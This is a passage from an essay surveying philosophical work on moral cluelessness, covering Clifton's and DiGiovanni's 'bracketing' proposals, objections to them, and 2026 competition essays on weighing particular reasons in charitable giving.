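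Clifton (2025), in *Bracketing cluelessness*, his plainer account of the theory, explains that bracketing is a rival view about what an altruist should do, not a shortcut to the best total consequences. The donor has to know what bednets do for children, and DiGiovanni's two conditions are much easier to meet there than for the whole future, where she hasn't met them. She doesn't claim that the effects on future generations cancel out. One reader complained that this solves the problem by ignoring it. Clifton answers that the known benefit to the child gives the donor a reason, and that being clueless about the effects on everyone else doesn't take it away.

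Bracketing can also imply that cruelty is wrong. If someone kicks a puppy, the puppy suffers, and we are clueless about the effects on everyone else, so only the effect on the puppy counts. But bracketing doesn't produce prohibitions in the ordinary sense. If kicking one puppy would reliably save two others from a kick, we could judge the effects on all three, and bracketing would recommend the kick.

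### Where to divide the effects

The most serious objection is that the answer depends on how we divide up the beneficiaries. Some divisions produce groups with conflicting interests. In Clifton's example, a campaign to reduce meat-eating spares farmed animals, but less farming may mean more habitat for wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than pleasure. If we can judge the effect on each group but not on both together, the effect on farmed animals counts for the campaign, the effect on wild animals counts against it, and bracketing gives no answer.

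We also have to decide what a beneficiary is. Persons seem the natural choice, since they are what we care about, but Clifton thinks bracketing over persons would seldom tell us what to do. He thinks dividing the world into regions of space and time works better. But nobody owes anything to a region. He calls this a choice between a division that is morally well motivated and one that gives intuitive answers, and he is open to the idea that regions are the best we can do.

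The theory can also rank three acts in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because we may set aside different people in each comparison. Kollin and colleagues offer a rule for choosing in such cases, and a version for sequences of choices that keeps one from paying to end up where one started. Clifton admits that they still have no good account of when to gather information that would change whom we set aside. One commenter worries that people who bracket will never learn about the areas they ignore.

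### Setting aside whole moral views

DiGiovanni applied the same idea to moral views in October 2025, in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*. He wanted to explain how conscience can settle the case of torture for someone who also gives a lot of weight to the impartial good. A natural method is to score each act on each view and take a weighted average. Suppose someone gives the impartial good a weight of 0.9 and conscience a weight of 0.1. Compared with donating, torture scores −100 on conscience and anywhere from −40 to 45 on the impartial good. The average then runs from

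0.9 × (−40) − 0.1 × 100 = −46 to 0.9 × 45 − 0.1 × 100 = 30.5

so torture and donating are incomparable, even all things considered. The silence of one view has infected the whole decision.

We could avoid this by choosing the act most likely to be permissible. Donating is certain to be permissible, and torture is only 90 per cent likely to be. But this rule ignores how much is at stake. Someone who is 51 per cent sure that shrimp hardly matter would eat them for a small pleasure, even though doing so is terrible on the other view. DiGiovanni instead sets aside the views on which the acts are incomparable and averages the rest. Here that leaves only conscience, which forbids the torture. He argues that if a view ranks neither act above the other, it provides no objection to either, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

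Moral views are also easier to divide in some ways than the effects of an act. We can't treat "the people whom the torture might happen to benefit" as a separate view, because no sensible moral view says that on balance we should torture someone for those people's sake. But it isn't always clear what counts as one view. DiGiovanni reports a case from Kuutti Lappalainen about an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a product. She could tell the press, which has the best consequences, or report it internally, which is more loyal. If she counts her morality as two views, a slightly partial consequentialism and an ethics of virtue, she may do either. If she splits each view into two, only one option is permissible, even though her convictions are the same.

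The method also has trouble with views that do give an answer. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.01 to a view that uses exact probabilities and implies that some cruel act would improve the far future by a million points. That view contributes 10,000 to the average, against −10 from conscience. DiGiovanni replies that the million rests on much weaker reasons than the −100, so we can't simply put both on one scale. He also expects the views against an obviously immoral act to outweigh any perverse views in its favor. Someone who thinks torture is wrong whatever the stakes will want a firmer guarantee, and could get it by refusing to average conscience with anything.

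### Starting from particular reasons

Some of the 2026 competition entries leave out the averages and begin with particular reasons. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* considers a gift of £1,000 to an anti-malaria charity. The cost is a modest reason against giving. The chance of saving a child and sparing the family grief is a strong, well-supported reason in favour. A surviving child may eat meat for decades, which could be a very large reason against giving, but nobody can say how large. The author accepts that we may remain clueless about the final answer, and insists only that the reason to save the child doesn't disappear.

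A commenter showed how to reverse the example. The essay in effect considers the children separately from all the animals. We can't judge the total effect on the animals, so the benefit to the children leaves us with a reason to give. But we could equally consider the animals that these children will eat separately from everyone else. We can expect those animals to suffer and are clueless about the rest, which leaves us with a reason not to give. The essay requires a reason to be backed by evidence of cause and effect. This excludes far-fetched stories in which a bednet ruins civilisation, but not the reversed argument, because there is good evidence that people eat animals.

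Another reader asked what the donor should do if she can't weigh her reasons. The essay doesn't really answer this. It describes her situation well, but DiGiovanni could accept the description and still say that the gift and the alternative are incomparable.

A bolder entry says that she can prefer one act without adding up the consequences, if she has a good reason for it and looks for an equally weighty reason against it but finds none. It compares this with expecting the sun to rise tomorrow. We can't rule out some unknown process that would prevent it, but we still expect it to rise because nobody has pointed to one.

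The case of the sun, however, meets both of DiGiovanni's conditions. Astronomers understand why it rises, and it has never failed to. People who looked for reasons against far-reaching projects have often found weighty ones, so when nobody has yet found a reason against such a project, that is much weaker evidence than in the sun's case. The method suits a donor choosing between a well-tested charity and an untested one for the sake of the children they will reach this year. It also suits a doctor who refuses to experiment on a patient without consent, since the patient's right is a reason she can identify and doesn't depend on what happens to anyone in a thousand years.
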